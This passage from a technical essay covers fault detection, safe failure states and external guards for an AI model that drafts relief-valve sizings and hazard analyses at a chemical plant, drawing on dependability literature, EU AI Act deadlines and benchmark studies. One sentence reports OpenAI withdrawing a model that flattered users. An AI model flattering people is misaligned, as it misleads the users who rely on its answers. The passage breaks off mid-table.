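Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe four states a system can be in: working, in error, safely failed and unsafely failed. A fault moves the system from working to error, and fault tolerance can bring it back before any harm results. Otherwise the system fails, though good design can still steer it towards a safe failure. A train that breaks down and stops has failed safely, with some delay, while one that crashes has failed unsafely, and recovery may involve changing the signalling system. For the relief-valve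 assistant, a withheld draft is usually a safe failure, and a signed draft with the wrong flow is an unsafe one.

### How much a check detects

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous faults that a check detects:

coverage = rate of detected dangerous faults / rate of all dangerous faults.

A crashed calculation tool does not count as dangerous here if it produces no draft. Fault rates matter more than the number of fault types detected, because a checker that detects nine types out of ten has poor coverage if the tenth is common.

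If the model's misreadings count as faults, the checker's coverage can be calculated from the fault-tree figures. Drafts are wrong in 0.010 of tasks, and superseded data sheets account for 0.002 of this. The checker catches nine in ten of the other errors but none of those caused by superseded data sheets, because it looks up the latent heat in the same index as the model. Its coverage is therefore 0.9 × 0.008 / 0.010, or 72 per cent. If it had its own source for the latent heat, its coverage would be 90 per cent.

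Coverage does not measure false alarms. Suppose the improved checker also rejects 5 per cent of sound drafts. At 20 drafts a day, it raises about one false alarm a day and one genuine alarm every five or six days, so about 17 in 20 rejections are wrong. Engineers would soon learn to override it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance for industrial plants that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with agencies in six other countries, warns that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further human error.

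Smaller departures can give earlier warning. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car that should stay at least a metre from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the design may be wrong. The plant could similarly count drafts that name a different solvent from the one in the operators' records, including drafts the engineer corrects. Repeated mismatches for one vessel suggest an old data sheet, while a sudden rise across many plants suggests the provider has changed something.

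### How quickly the response must come

The time to detect a fault plus the time to react must be shorter than the time in which the fault can cause harm:

t<sub>detect</sub> + t<sub>react</sub> < t<sub>harm</sub>.

Car engineers call the limit on the right the fault-tolerant time interval, and process engineers call it the process safety time.

Suppose that a provider runs the assistant for many plants and handles 500 requests an hour. A fault corrupts 1 per cent of the answers. The provider takes six hours to detect the fault and one hour to withdraw the system, which gives

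500 × 0.01 × (6 + 1) = 35 wrong answers.

Halving the detection time would prevent 15 wrong answers, while halving the withdrawal time would prevent two or three. Detection can take far longer than six hours. The retrieval system with superseded bank rules gave them out for 2,880 hours. At five wrong answers an hour, a fault lasting that long would produce 14,400.

Whether seven hours is fast enough depends on what the plants do with the answers. If engineers take a day to sign a draft and another week to order the valve, none of the 35 wrong drafts can have led to a valve being fitted to a vessel by then. But the plants still have the drafts after the provider withdraws the assistant, and the provider may not know which 35 of the 3,500 answers it issued in those seven hours are wrong. If finding them takes two weeks, some of the orders will already have gone out, and the reaction will have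 come too late even though the provider switched the assistant off on the first day.

If the same service told operators whether they could safely restart a pump, a wrong answer might cause harm within minutes. The provider would have to check each answer before releasing it. This check would bring the detection time close to zero for the faults it covers, but other faults would still go unnoticed until someone complained.

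### Safeguards that fail unnoticed

A latent fault in the checker reduces coverage without changing anything the engineers see. Suppose that the checker fails on average once in 1,000 hours and that engineers test it once a week, or every 168 hours, and repair it immediately if it has failed. A failure can happen at any point between tests, so on average it lasts about half a week before anyone finds it. The checker is therefore dead for about

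168 / (2 × 1,000) = 8.4 per cent of the time.

The exact formula allows for the fact that a dead checker can't fail again, and gives 8.0 per cent:

1 − (1 − e<sup>−0.168</sup>) / 0.168 = 0.080.

In the fault tree with independent safeguards, the checker missed 10 per cent of errors. If that figure applies only while the checker is working, its 8 per cent dead time raises the overall miss rate to 0.92 × 0.1 + 0.08 × 1 = 0.172, and the chance of a wrong valve size being signed rises from 0.0002 to about 0.00034 per task. Testing the checker every day would cut its dead time to about 1.2 per cent and the risk to 0.00022.

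These figures assume that the test finds every failure. Wu's 67 empty checks each reported a pass, so engineers have to submit drafts with known errors and confirm that the checker rejects them. They also have to plant more than one kind of error. Suppose that the weekly test covers half of the checker's failures, such as those that affect arithmetic, and that nobody looks for the rest, such as those that affect units, until the end of the year. Averaged over that year, the checker would have an undiscovered defect more than three-quarters of the time.

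### Containing the fault

Once someone has found the old latent heat value in one draft, the next step is to stop it from spreading. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend dividing a system into "fault containment regions", which limit how far a fault in one component can affect the others. At the plant, engineers would block the old data sheet, every unsigned draft that used it, any copy of the value in the assistant's memory and any valve order not yet shipped, while work on other vessels could continue.

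Engineers need good records to contain a fault narrowly. In the shared service, the provider's logs might show that all the corrupted answers came from one server, which handled 5 per cent of requests. Engineers would then have to recheck only 175 drafts, instead of all 3,500, to find the 35 wrong ones. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest treating logging as a possible critical function, and point to how hard it was to demonstrate failures of Horizon, the British Post Office's computer system.

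If the cause is unknown, it is safer to withhold every draft that could be affected, then narrow the block as evidence comes in.

### Four safe states for the assistant

The best state to move to depends on which part is faulty and on what is happening at the vessel.

| Safe state | What the engineer receives | When it works | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | A notice that no draft is coming, with the reason | The vessel is not yet in service | The vessel is running with a valve that may be too small |
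| Answer without the faulty tool and say so | The overpressure events and source data, with the flow left blank | The calculation tool is down | The model fills in the flow itself |
| Return the last verified result | The last signed analysis, with its date | Nothing about the vessel has changed since that date | The solvent has changed |
| Hand over to a person | The request, the documents and a description of the fault | A qualified engineer has time to do the calculation | Nobody is available or still has the skill |

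Returning the last verified result is the worst choice for the vessel with the new solvent. That result, 3 kilograms per second, was correct for the old solvent, but the plant needs to avoid using it for the new one. The assistant should return an old result only if the plant's change records show no relevant change since the result's date, so it cannot use this option when those records are faulty.

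Software outside the model should add a warning to a reduced answer, because models that repeat a wrong tool result seldom add one themselves. It should also leave the flow blank so that the model can't offer a substitute.

In a 2025 guide, Spain's agency for supervising AI (AESIA, 2025) describes a system that ranks employees for promotion but lacks data on some of them. The agency proposes listing those employees so that staff can find the missing data, and also producing an alternative ranking with estimates based on employees whose data are complete. A list of vessels with missing data would help the plant, but filling the gaps with estimates can be dangerous, because an estimate based on other solvents could put 400 kilojoules per kilogram back into the draft.

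If a plant hands the assistant's work to people, it needs enough of them to do it. If sizing a valve by hand takes four hours, 20 requests a day would occupy ten engineers. The plant therefore needs to decide in advance which requests come first, starting with vessels already in service whose contents have changed. CISA also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails. This loss is a latent fault, and the plant can test for it by having engineers size a few valves each month without the assistant.

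People may also miss the handover. AESIA advises providers to build in an alert, followed by automatic shutdown if nobody responds within a time established as safe. Shutting down the assistant is a good default only if the vessel is safe without an answer.

### When silence is dangerous

As the STPA table showed, a missing draft is harmless only while the vessel is out of service. Suppose operators have already filled the vessel with the new solvent when the assistant detects a fault in its index and stops. Nobody has received a wrong answer, but the vessel is running with an undersized valve.

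In that case the plant has to put both the assistant and the vessel into a safe state. Operators could take the vessel out of service until an engineer has signed a correct analysis. Better still, the plant could require a signed analysis for the new solvent before anyone fills the vessel, so that an assistant that gives no answer delays production without exposing anyone to the hazard.

Driverless taxis also show that avoiding one hazard does not make a system safe. A taxi that avoids every collision can still put people at risk by delaying an ambulance. Bloomfield and Rushby cite dozens of incidents in which, according to the City of San Francisco, driverless taxis interfered with emergency crews.

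Silence is also dangerous when people take it as good news. Suppose the assistant monitors the plant's change records and alerts the engineers whenever a change leaves a valve too small. If no alert arrives, either every valve is large enough or the monitoring has stopped. Engineers can tell which by having the assistant send a report every morning and treating a missing report as an alarm. The report should also cover a fictitious vessel with an undersized valve. If the assistant fails to flag that vessel, engineers know the monitoring is broken even though the report arrived on time.

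### Fail-safe, fail-operational and graceful degradation

A *fail-safe* system stops providing its service after a fault and moves to a state with acceptable risk. A *fail-operational* system keeps providing its service, which is necessary when there is no safe way to stop, as with aircraft flight controls. *Graceful degradation* is between the two, because the system keeps running but does less or works more slowly.

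Guidance often treats fail-safe behaviour and graceful degradation as the same thing. Inside Telecom's *CISA, Five Eyes Partners Guidance on AI Integration in OT Systems* quotes a recommendation for "failsafe mechanisms" that let AI systems "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". A designer has to decide which operations must continue. The plant can wait for a draft, so the assistant can be fail-safe. If only the calculation tool is down, the assistant can degrade gracefully by providing the source data without a calculated flow. The purchasing system should release an order only after both the checker and the engineer approve it, so that a checker that has stopped working blocks orders.

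Fail-operational designs usually need more redundancy than fail-safe ones. A disagreement between two independent channels reveals a fault but not which channel has it, so the system has to stop or fall back. With three channels, two working ones can outvote a faulty one and the system can keep operating. But if the channels are three copies of a model that read the same outdated data sheet, all three will give the same wrong figure of 3 kilograms per second, and voting won't catch the error.

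AESIA's other example has the same limit. Police stations use an AI system to help detect false reports, and the provider runs it in several data centres so that a failure at one site does not interrupt the service. This protects against a lost server or power cut, but not against a wrong answer that every site would give.

### Recovering and requalifying

Restoring a backup repairs a fault only if the backup predates the fault. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering model within about a day because it still had the previous one. The plant changed its solvent two years ago and never removed the old sheet from the index, so every backup of the index since then contains the same fault. Engineers have to correct the index, then review every analysis of that vessel since the solvent changed.

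Before the system returns to service, they should test it with the original fault, new faults and clean cases, as in the earlier test plan. They also need evidence that the corruption in the shared service has gone. About 300 consecutive correct answers (three divided by the failure rate) would show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent are corrupt. At 500 requests an hour, collecting these would take 36 minutes. Showing that fewer than 0.1 per cent are corrupt would take six hours. The provider can collect this evidence without releasing the answers, but somebody has to know which answers are correct.

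How much confidence engineers can take from a failure-free run also depends on what they already know about the system. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if a system has run for *n* hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance of another *n* hours without failure is about even. If engineers have examined its design and are 95 per cent confident that it contains no faults, the same run makes another 10*n* failure-free hours likely. Engineers might be able to reach that initial confidence for a short, conventional checking program. Bloomfield and Rushby do not think they can for a learned component, because nobody understands its internal workings well enough.

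Fixing faults as they appear may achieve little in such a component. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from Koopman, who writes about the safety of self-driving cars. Two systems each fail once in a million requests. The first contains 100 faults, each causing a failure once in 100 million requests. The second contains 100,000 faults, each causing a failure once in 100 billion requests. After a billion requests, engineers will have seen practically all the faults in the first system but only about 1 per cent of those in the second. Repairing those faults would almost eliminate failures in the first system but reduce them by only about 1 per cent in the second.

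The example is illustrative and not based on measurements of any language model. Still, a provider that has repaired hundreds of faults cannot conclude from that number alone that its model has few left.

### Simple guards around a learned component

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two ways of making such a system safe. In the trustworthiness perspective, developers try to make the learned component itself reliable through training, testing and internal restrictions. In the dependability perspective, engineers assume that it will sometimes fail and surround it with simpler parts that they can analyse thoroughly. Most systems combine the two, but Bloomfield and Rushby favour relying on the simpler parts wherever a failure could do serious harm.

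The argument builds on the point made with fault trees, that neither testing nor understanding the design can establish that a learned component has a very low failure rate. Engineers can, however, thoroughly understand a guard, a small conventional program that checks what the component does and intervenes when necessary. If the guard can prevent the harm by itself, the safety case needs only weak assumptions about the component.

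In one example, learned software flies a drone while a conventional navigation system checks whether the drone is still inside its permitted airspace. If the drone reaches the boundary, a conventional guidance system takes over. Keeping the drone inside the boundary therefore depends only on the conventional systems, however badly the learned software flies.

Relief-valve sizing suits this approach because a conventional program can check the result. Bloomfield and Rushby argue more generally that it does not matter how an AI system produced a design if reliable verification tools accept it. The tools have to cover the design, however, so a checker whose equations do not apply to a boiling mixture should reject the draft.

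A simple guard can still be a nuisance if it rejects correct designs. Suppose the lowest latent heat of any solvent on the site is 250 kilojoules per kilogram. A guard could reject every valve that passes less than 1,200 / 250 = 4.8 kilograms per second in the solvent fire. It would stop the undersized valve without needing information about the vessel's contents, but it would also reject the correct valve, which passes 4 kilograms per second.

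Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several guards, each suited to a narrow set of conditions, with a reliable detector to choose among them. The plant could set a separate limit for each solvent and use the operators' records to choose which limit applies. For the new solvent the limit would be 1,200 / 300 = 4, so the guard would accept the correct valve and reject the one that passes 3. This works only if the records are right, so the simplest guard now depends on another source of data.

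They also recommend layers, as in nuclear power stations. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes if conditions begin to leave the safe range, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if they actually leave it. The shutdown system provides the strong guarantee. The limitation system makes shutdowns rarer, which matters because they are disruptive and expensive.

The same division could help a self-driving car. Its main system might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A simple emergency system would treat the object only as an obstruction and brake hard. A middle layer that also treated it as an obstruction could change lanes earlier, so that the emergency system never had to act.

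Every extra layer makes the system more complex and may introduce new failures, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge. A guard is worth adding only if it prevents more harm than its own faults and false alarms cause.

### When the guard is learned too

A self-driving car's guard needs the positions of pedestrians, and usually it can get them only from learned software that interprets camera images and other sensor data. If the guard and the main system use the same output from that software, both will miss any pedestrian the output omits. The relief-valve checker has the same problem when it shares the model's index, even though the checker contains no learned component.

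Giving the guard its own learned software helps, but engineers can't say by how much. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to show that the two would fail independently and no strong reason to expect it, because some situations are hard for every system to interpret. (The correlated errors of language models, discussed with fault trees, support them.)

Combining several sources of information can also go wrong. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle, an unknown object and "other", and never worked out where she was heading. Bloomfield and Rushby say that methods have since improved, but that nobody knows how to provide assurance for them.

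The table applies their reasoning to the relief-valve assistant.

| Guard | Where it gets the vessel's contents | Strength of assurance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | None |
| Conventional checker | The model's index | Weak, because an old sheet misleads both |
| A different language model | Its own reading of the operators' scanned logs | Weak, because the models may make the same mistakes |
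| Conventional checker | The operators' database | Potentially strong, if the database is reliable |
| Both of the last two | Both sources | Potentially strong, with fewer errors reaching the conventional checker |

Restrictions built into a language model are even harder to count as a separate safeguard, because they depend on the same interpretation of the request as the answer does. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that these restrictions can help, but they do not accept that anyone can assure the benefit. They worry that as models improve, developers will trust the internal restrictions and remove external checks.

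Some of their remarks on language models are out of date, including the claim that these models have no explicit model of the world and so should be expected to fail often. But the case for external guards requires only the weaker claim that nobody can yet establish how rarely a model will fail dangerously.

A more serious difficulty is that no simple guard can detect every important mistake. A program can compare solvent names and repeat a division, but it can't easily tell whether the assistant was right to dismiss a blocked outlet. A fixed list can require a reason in the draft for dismissing it, but an engineer or another learned component must still judge that reason. The plant should therefore not claim the same assurance for that part of the draft as for the arithmetic.

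### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. The article requires technical and organisational measures to achieve this.

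Redundancy is optional under Article 15(4), which states that robustness "may be achieved" through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". For systems that continue to learn in use, providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Article 15 sets no minimum diagnostic coverage and no time limit for responding to a fault, so providers have to justify their own.

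A recital in the Act's explanatory introduction, as quoted by AESIA, mentions mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when certain anomalies occur or when it operates outside set boundaries. AESIA's own advice on alerts, shutdown and backups is not legally binding.

These requirements do not apply yet. The Act already had separate starting dates for two groups of high-risk systems, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both:

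- 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act
- 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027, for systems that are high-risk because they are, or form a safety component of, products covered by the laws in Annex I

The relief-valve assistant probably falls outside both groups. The infrastructure entries in Annex III, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists them, cover digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but not chemical plants in general. Annex I probably does not apply either, because the assistant helps to design the protection for a vessel but is not a component of the vessel or the valve. The definition of a safety component still refers to a component of a product or of an AI system, though a regulator could point out that the 2026 amendments count an AI system as one if its failure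 would endanger health and safety.

The requirements apply to a high-risk assistant that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A provider that replaces the language model inside an existing assistant would therefore have to decide whether the replacement is a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

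## When the assistant helps write the safety analysis

Engineers also use language models to write safety analyses, for example by asking for a first draft of a fault tree or an FMEA table. The assistant can leave out a hazard, and later steps will probably not reveal the gap.

### A gap that later steps inherit

Suppose the plant's team asks the assistant to draft the fault tree for a wrong valve size, and the draft omits that the checker reads the same index as the model. Every branch is plausible, but the calculated probability is 0.0002 per task instead of at least 0.00056.

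The team then tests the faults in the tree, adds safeguards against them and cites the tree as evidence that the system is safe. None of this work reveals that the shared index is missing, because it all starts from that tree. An invented hazard does less damage, because somebody looks into it, finds nothing and deletes it.

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) points out that a plausible but incomplete hazard list does not count as a malfunction under current definitions. The program ran, and every entry may be correct. The team therefore has to name omission as a failure mode of the drafting assistant. In an FMEA row, the assistant's function would be to list every credible cause, and the effect of an omission would be that nobody tests for or guards against the missing cause. The detection score should be close to 10 unless the team has a check that does not start from the draft.

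### How a draft narrows the engineer's search

Siddique argues that an incomplete draft also makes the reviewing engineer less likely to find what is missing, through four mechanisms:

1. The draft frames the problem. If an assistant lists the hazards of a care robot as collisions and mechanical failures, the engineer may not think about how a person with dementia would react to it.
2. Checking takes attention away from searching. An engineer can finish checking 40 rows, but can never finish looking for a 41st.
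3. Disagreement lowers confidence. An engineer who thinks of a hazard that the draft lacks may wonder whether it is real.
4. Managers cut the schedule because they have seen the assistant produce a draft in minutes.

The model turns these into numbers. Let q<sub>A</sub> = 0.65 be the share of hazards that the assistant finds, and q<sub>E</sub> = 0.85 the share that an engineer finds working alone. Framing leaves the engineer with 0.8 of the usual ability to find a missing hazard, checking leaves 0.3 of that, and self-doubt leaves 0.7 of what remains:

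0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168.

The shorter schedule multiplies this by another 0.6. The engineer therefore finds a hazard missing from the draft with probability 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85, or about 0.09. The assistant missed 35 per cent of the hazards, so the two together find

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.68.

The engineer alone would have found 0.85. Without any of the four effects, the same arrangement would have found 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.85 = 0.95, so in this model the assistant's value depends heavily on how its draft affects the engineer.

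All these values are assumptions. Siddique says nobody has measured them in safety engineering and calls for experiments to do so. The attention factor matters most, since it alone lowers the result from 0.89 to 0.72. It is also questionable because it equates 30 per cent of the effort with 30 per cent of the finds, and an engineer might find most of the missing hazards in the first few hours.

Under milder assumptions, the result has the same direction but is smaller. If each of the four effects reduces the engineer's ability to find what the draft lacks by only 10 per cent, the pair finds 0.845, almost exactly what the engineer finds alone. To do as well with this assistant as alone, the engineer has to keep about 67 per cent of that ability.

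Siddique also calculates how good the assistant would have to be for this arrangement to do no harm, and gives the answer as 0.74. The formula in the paper gives a different number. With r = 0.168 × 0.6 = 0.1008, it requires

q<sub>A</sub> ≥ q<sub>E</sub>(1 − r) / (1 − r × q<sub>E</sub>) = 0.764 / 0.914 = 0.84.

If an assistant found 0.74 of the hazards, the total would be only 0.76, nine points below what the engineer finds alone. A team that used the printed threshold could approve an assistant that makes the team's analyses worse.

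### Four ways to divide the work

Siddique compares this arrangement with three others, using the same abilities for the engineer and the assistant.

| Arrangement | Share of hazards found | What the figure assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant drafts and an engineer reviews | 0.68 | One engineer with 40 per cent less time |
| Engineers and assistant work separately, then a lead engineer merges the lists | 0.88 | Three engineers |
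| Engineers do the analysis and the assistant handles formatting and cross-references | 0.84 | Few tasks end up on the wrong side of the line |
| An engineer drafts and the assistant looks for gaps | 0.90 | One engineer with the usual time |

The 0.88 for separate work owes almost nothing to the assistant. The formula subtracts blind spots that everyone shares and then the hazards that everyone happens to miss:

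1 − 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.15<sup>3</sup> × 0.35 = 0.879.

Without the assistant, the final factor of 0.35 drops out and the result is 0.878. Three engineers would also improve the first arrangement, from 0.68 to 0.73. The 0.85 baseline is also not directly comparable, because it makes no deduction for shared blind spots. The formula for separate work gives one engineer 0.775 alone and 0.843 with the assistant. In this model, then, an independent assistant adds about seven points for a plant with one safety engineer and almost nothing for a plant with three.

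The fourth arrangement looks best, but its figure leaves out the pressure of time. The engineer finds 0.85 of the hazards first. The assistant then looks for the rest, with its search somewhat limited by the engineer's list, and the engineer accepts 70 per cent of its correct suggestions:

0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.90.

Under Siddique's definition, a shorter schedule can affect the engineer's first draft here too. If managers cut the time by the same 40 per cent, the engineer's share falls to 0.51 and the total to 0.67, slightly worse than having the assistant write the first draft. The engineer needs about 92 per cent of the usual time for this arrangement to match an engineer working alone. A plant that adopts this arrangement should therefore set the time for the first draft before anyone sees how fast the assistant is.

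### How well engineers review what a machine wrote

The model relies on the assumption that drafts make reviewers less effective, and the evidence for that comes mostly from outside safety engineering. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on work beyond the AI's abilities.

Experts may resist automation bias better than most people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four without such evidence tested experts on tasks that fitted their own work. People's attitudes towards AI also matter. They predicted success better than demographic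 factors did in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment in which 2,784 people extracted emissions data from company reports.

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, is less hopeful, citing an older review by Parasuraman and Manzey which found that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices and that training alone does not prevent them. Tan also cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, right or wrong. A drafting assistant that gives a fluent reason for each hazard could have the same effect.

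These results are hard to apply to hazard lists, because an engineer can examine a recommendation but not a hazard that was left out. Experts who catch wrong entries may still fail to notice missing ones.

The plant could measure this directly. The team would take finished analyses that several engineers have agreed on and delete 40 hazards from copies of them. One group of engineers would analyse the same systems from scratch, and another would start from the shortened drafts. If the first group finds 34 of the 40, its rate matches Siddique's 0.85. At that rate, if the assistant finds 0.65 of the hazards, the second group must restore at least 23 of the 40 for engineers starting from the assistant's draft to find as many hazards as those working from scratch. The test is probably too easy, because engineers had already found each deleted hazard, so a poor result would be stronger evidence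 than a good one.

### Tests on HAZOP, STPA and fault trees

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT for STPA on an automatic emergency brake and an electricity demand system. They found it potentially inadequate without human intervention, although with careful design it might outperform human experts. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models, including GPT-4o, the same piping diagram. All four produced worksheets that scored above 86 per cent for similarity to an expert's, yet only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. The models also favoured procedures over other kinds of safeguard, which matters because a written instruction is a poor substitute for a device such as a relief valve.

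Those models are now old, as are the ones in the main fault-tree test. *JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models a finished fault tree and had them question a simulated user until they had located every fault. The user answered vaguely and sometimes corrected an earlier statement. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 53.8 per cent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 53.0 per cent and GPT-5 in 50.3 per cent. The most common mistake was poor planning, such as repeating a question the user had already answered.

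This test measures how well a model uses a fault tree, so it gives little evidence about whether a model can write one. How Wang and colleagues built the test is more relevant. Experts wrote the trees for three failure scenarios, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the other 123, which experts then reviewed for correct logic and structure. If a draft left out a cause, the answer key would omit it too, and no model could lose marks for missing it.

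*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool that makes some omissions visible. For every control action, ordinary software creates an empty slot for each of the four kinds of unsafe action, and the language model has to fill the slot or explain why it does not apply. The results still varied widely by model. GPT-4o produced 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. More entries do not necessarily mean more real hazards, but an engineer who saw only the shorter list could not know how many more entries another model would have produced.

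The slots do not guarantee a complete analysis. The software creates them from a control structure that the model also writes, so a controller missing from that structure gets no slots. In one set of runs, eight of a model's answers broke off early, and the tool recorded them as "not applicable". The log records that they broke off, but an engineer reading only the table could think the model had judged those slots not applicable. The plant would do better to give such slots a separate label and block the analysis until somebody fills them.

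### The newest test, on car hazards

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine more recent models, including GPT-5.5, on real hazard analyses from the car industry. In every case, the car produces drive force that nobody asked for. The models had to describe what could happen, then rate how often the situation arises, how severe the harm would be and how well people could avoid it. These ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, or "QM" when ordinary quality management is enough.

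The models were poor at the ratings. GPT-5.5 scored best on the ASIL, with 0.261 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare levels the same weight as common ones. It chose the correct level in 41.5 per cent of cases. Two engineers reviewing the reference answers had agreed about 90 per cent of the time, so disagreement among experts does not explain the low scores. A few fixed rules, such as rating any collision with a pedestrian as severe, scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

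Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the share of ASIL A, B and C cases that they wrongly rated QM from 14.9 to 41.0 per cent across all nine models. This error is dangerous because a hazard rated QM stays in the table but gets none of the safety requirements that an ASIL would bring, which in practice is almost the same as omitting it.

Wu and colleagues conclude that models are much better at describing hazards than at rating them, but their scores only partly support this. The models identified the people at risk almost perfectly, but the best score for preserving the chain of causes and the details of the scenario was 0.20 out of 1. In one example, the experts described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle that had been 33 metres ahead. The model wrote that the car was on a straight road and hit the vehicle in front, omitting the slope and the distance. The scenario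 as printed gives the distance but does not mention a slope, so the model may not have been told about the slope.

The test covers a single type of malfunction, and newer models have since come out, but it is still better evidence than most. In *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering and found that many used small or public examples, which a model may have seen in training. Recurring problems included missed rare hazards, duplicates and weak safeguards. An engineer with little time is also likely to miss rare hazards, so the engineer's review may be least effective at catching those omissions.

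### What an assistant does well

Safety analyses done without an assistant are often rushed. Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025), in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, describe manual FMEA as labour-intensive and prone to analysts' biases, and say that companies often treat it as a compliance exercise. An engineer who copies last year's table is relying on someone else's draft, as is one who starts from an assistant's.

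Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, report that an assistant can produce about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. They intend engineers to use the time saved for review. At three minutes a row, that review would take ten hours, and it would not cover anything the assistant left out.

An assistant can also help most as a second analyst. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who finds 80 per cent of hazards and an AI that finds only 60 per cent. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 8 per cent. Independence is doubtful, since some hazards are hard for everyone to find. But even if the AI misses 80 per cent of the hazards that the person misses, both miss only 16 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the person alone. As long as the engineer finishes a list first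 and has no less time for it than usual, the AI's later suggestions cannot remove anything from that list. The engineer does, however, have to spend time rejecting bad suggestions.

Adding models to a review may help less than adding people. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts and language models listed the limitations of research papers on microbes and cancer. The models tended to pick the same limitations, while the experts' lists complemented each other. But each model's list combined points from several experts, which is useful to an engineer working alone. If the same is true of hazard lists, a plant with money for extra reviewers should spend it on a second engineer before a second model.

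Giving a model good documents also helps. In *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026), a model writing reports on engine faults covered 34 per cent of the expected causal chains from its own knowledge and 71 per cent when it had the engine's FMEA. The improvement depends on someone having already written an FMEA, however, and the model still missed 29 per cent of the chains.

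Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose linking every generated hazard to its source, its assumptions and the record of its review. These links help an engineer check the existing entries. The team can also use them to find gaps by looking for drawings or change records that no entry cites and asking why. At the plant, an uncited drawing of a blocked outlet would be worth checking.

### Qualifying the tool

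Some engineers think that using an AI assistant for safety analysis creates nothing new to regulate. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026) argues that safety-critical industries already accept tools with uncertified inner workings, provided that qualified people verify the outputs. For cars, ISO 26262 has a procedure for deciding when this verification is enough. The team first assesses whether a faulty tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one, and then how confident it is that the rest of the process would prevent or catch it.

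The answers determine the tool's confidence level, from 1 to 3. A tool gets level 1, and needs no qualification, if it cannot cause or miss an error or if the team is highly confident of catching one. Medium confidence gives level 2 and low confidence gives level 3. At levels 2 and 3, the team has to qualify the tool, for example by validating it or assessing how its makers developed it.

An assistant that drafts a hazard list can introduce an error, so whether it needs qualification depends on the second question. A team might answer that an engineer reviews every draft, claim high confidence and conclude that it doesn't. That answer relies on the engineer noticing omissions, which Siddique expects the draft to make harder. A more cautious team would claim low confidence until it had results from something like the deleted-hazard test. Validating the assistant would then be difficult, because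 the team would need systems whose hazards it already knew in full, and a new version of the model could make the results obsolete.

Aviation's tool standard, DO-330, instead bases the required level of qualification on the tool's potential effect on the software's development and on how critical that software is.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is a planned technical specification on functional safety and AI, and Annex C of its first part covers AI-based software tools. In March 2026 Siddique listed that part as a committee draft, a stage at which the text can still change. According to Siddique, the annex classifies an AI tool's output as correct or incorrect and then addresses whether people can catch the errors. Siddique objects that it does not account for who drafts first, even though the same tool can help in one arrangement and do harm in another.

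The objection is fair, but a team can answer part of it within the existing rules. If the written requirement is "list every credible cause of overpressure", then an incomplete list is an incorrect output, and the team has to say how it would detect one. Having the engineer write a list before opening the draft, and then comparing the two, would be a stronger check than having the engineer review the draft, which would be weak on its own.

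### A separate decision for each piece of work

Tan's framework, published in October 2026, calls for a separate decision about each unit of work instead of one decision about whether to trust an AI tool. Each unit has a record of what the result must satisfy, who or what accepts it, what happens if it is not accepted, and what evidence supports the arrangement. If the evidence is incomplete, the unit is "not ready" and the work continues under the existing process, without AI.

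Tan describes six arrangements. Five of them could suit the plant as follows:

| Piece of work | Arrangement | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
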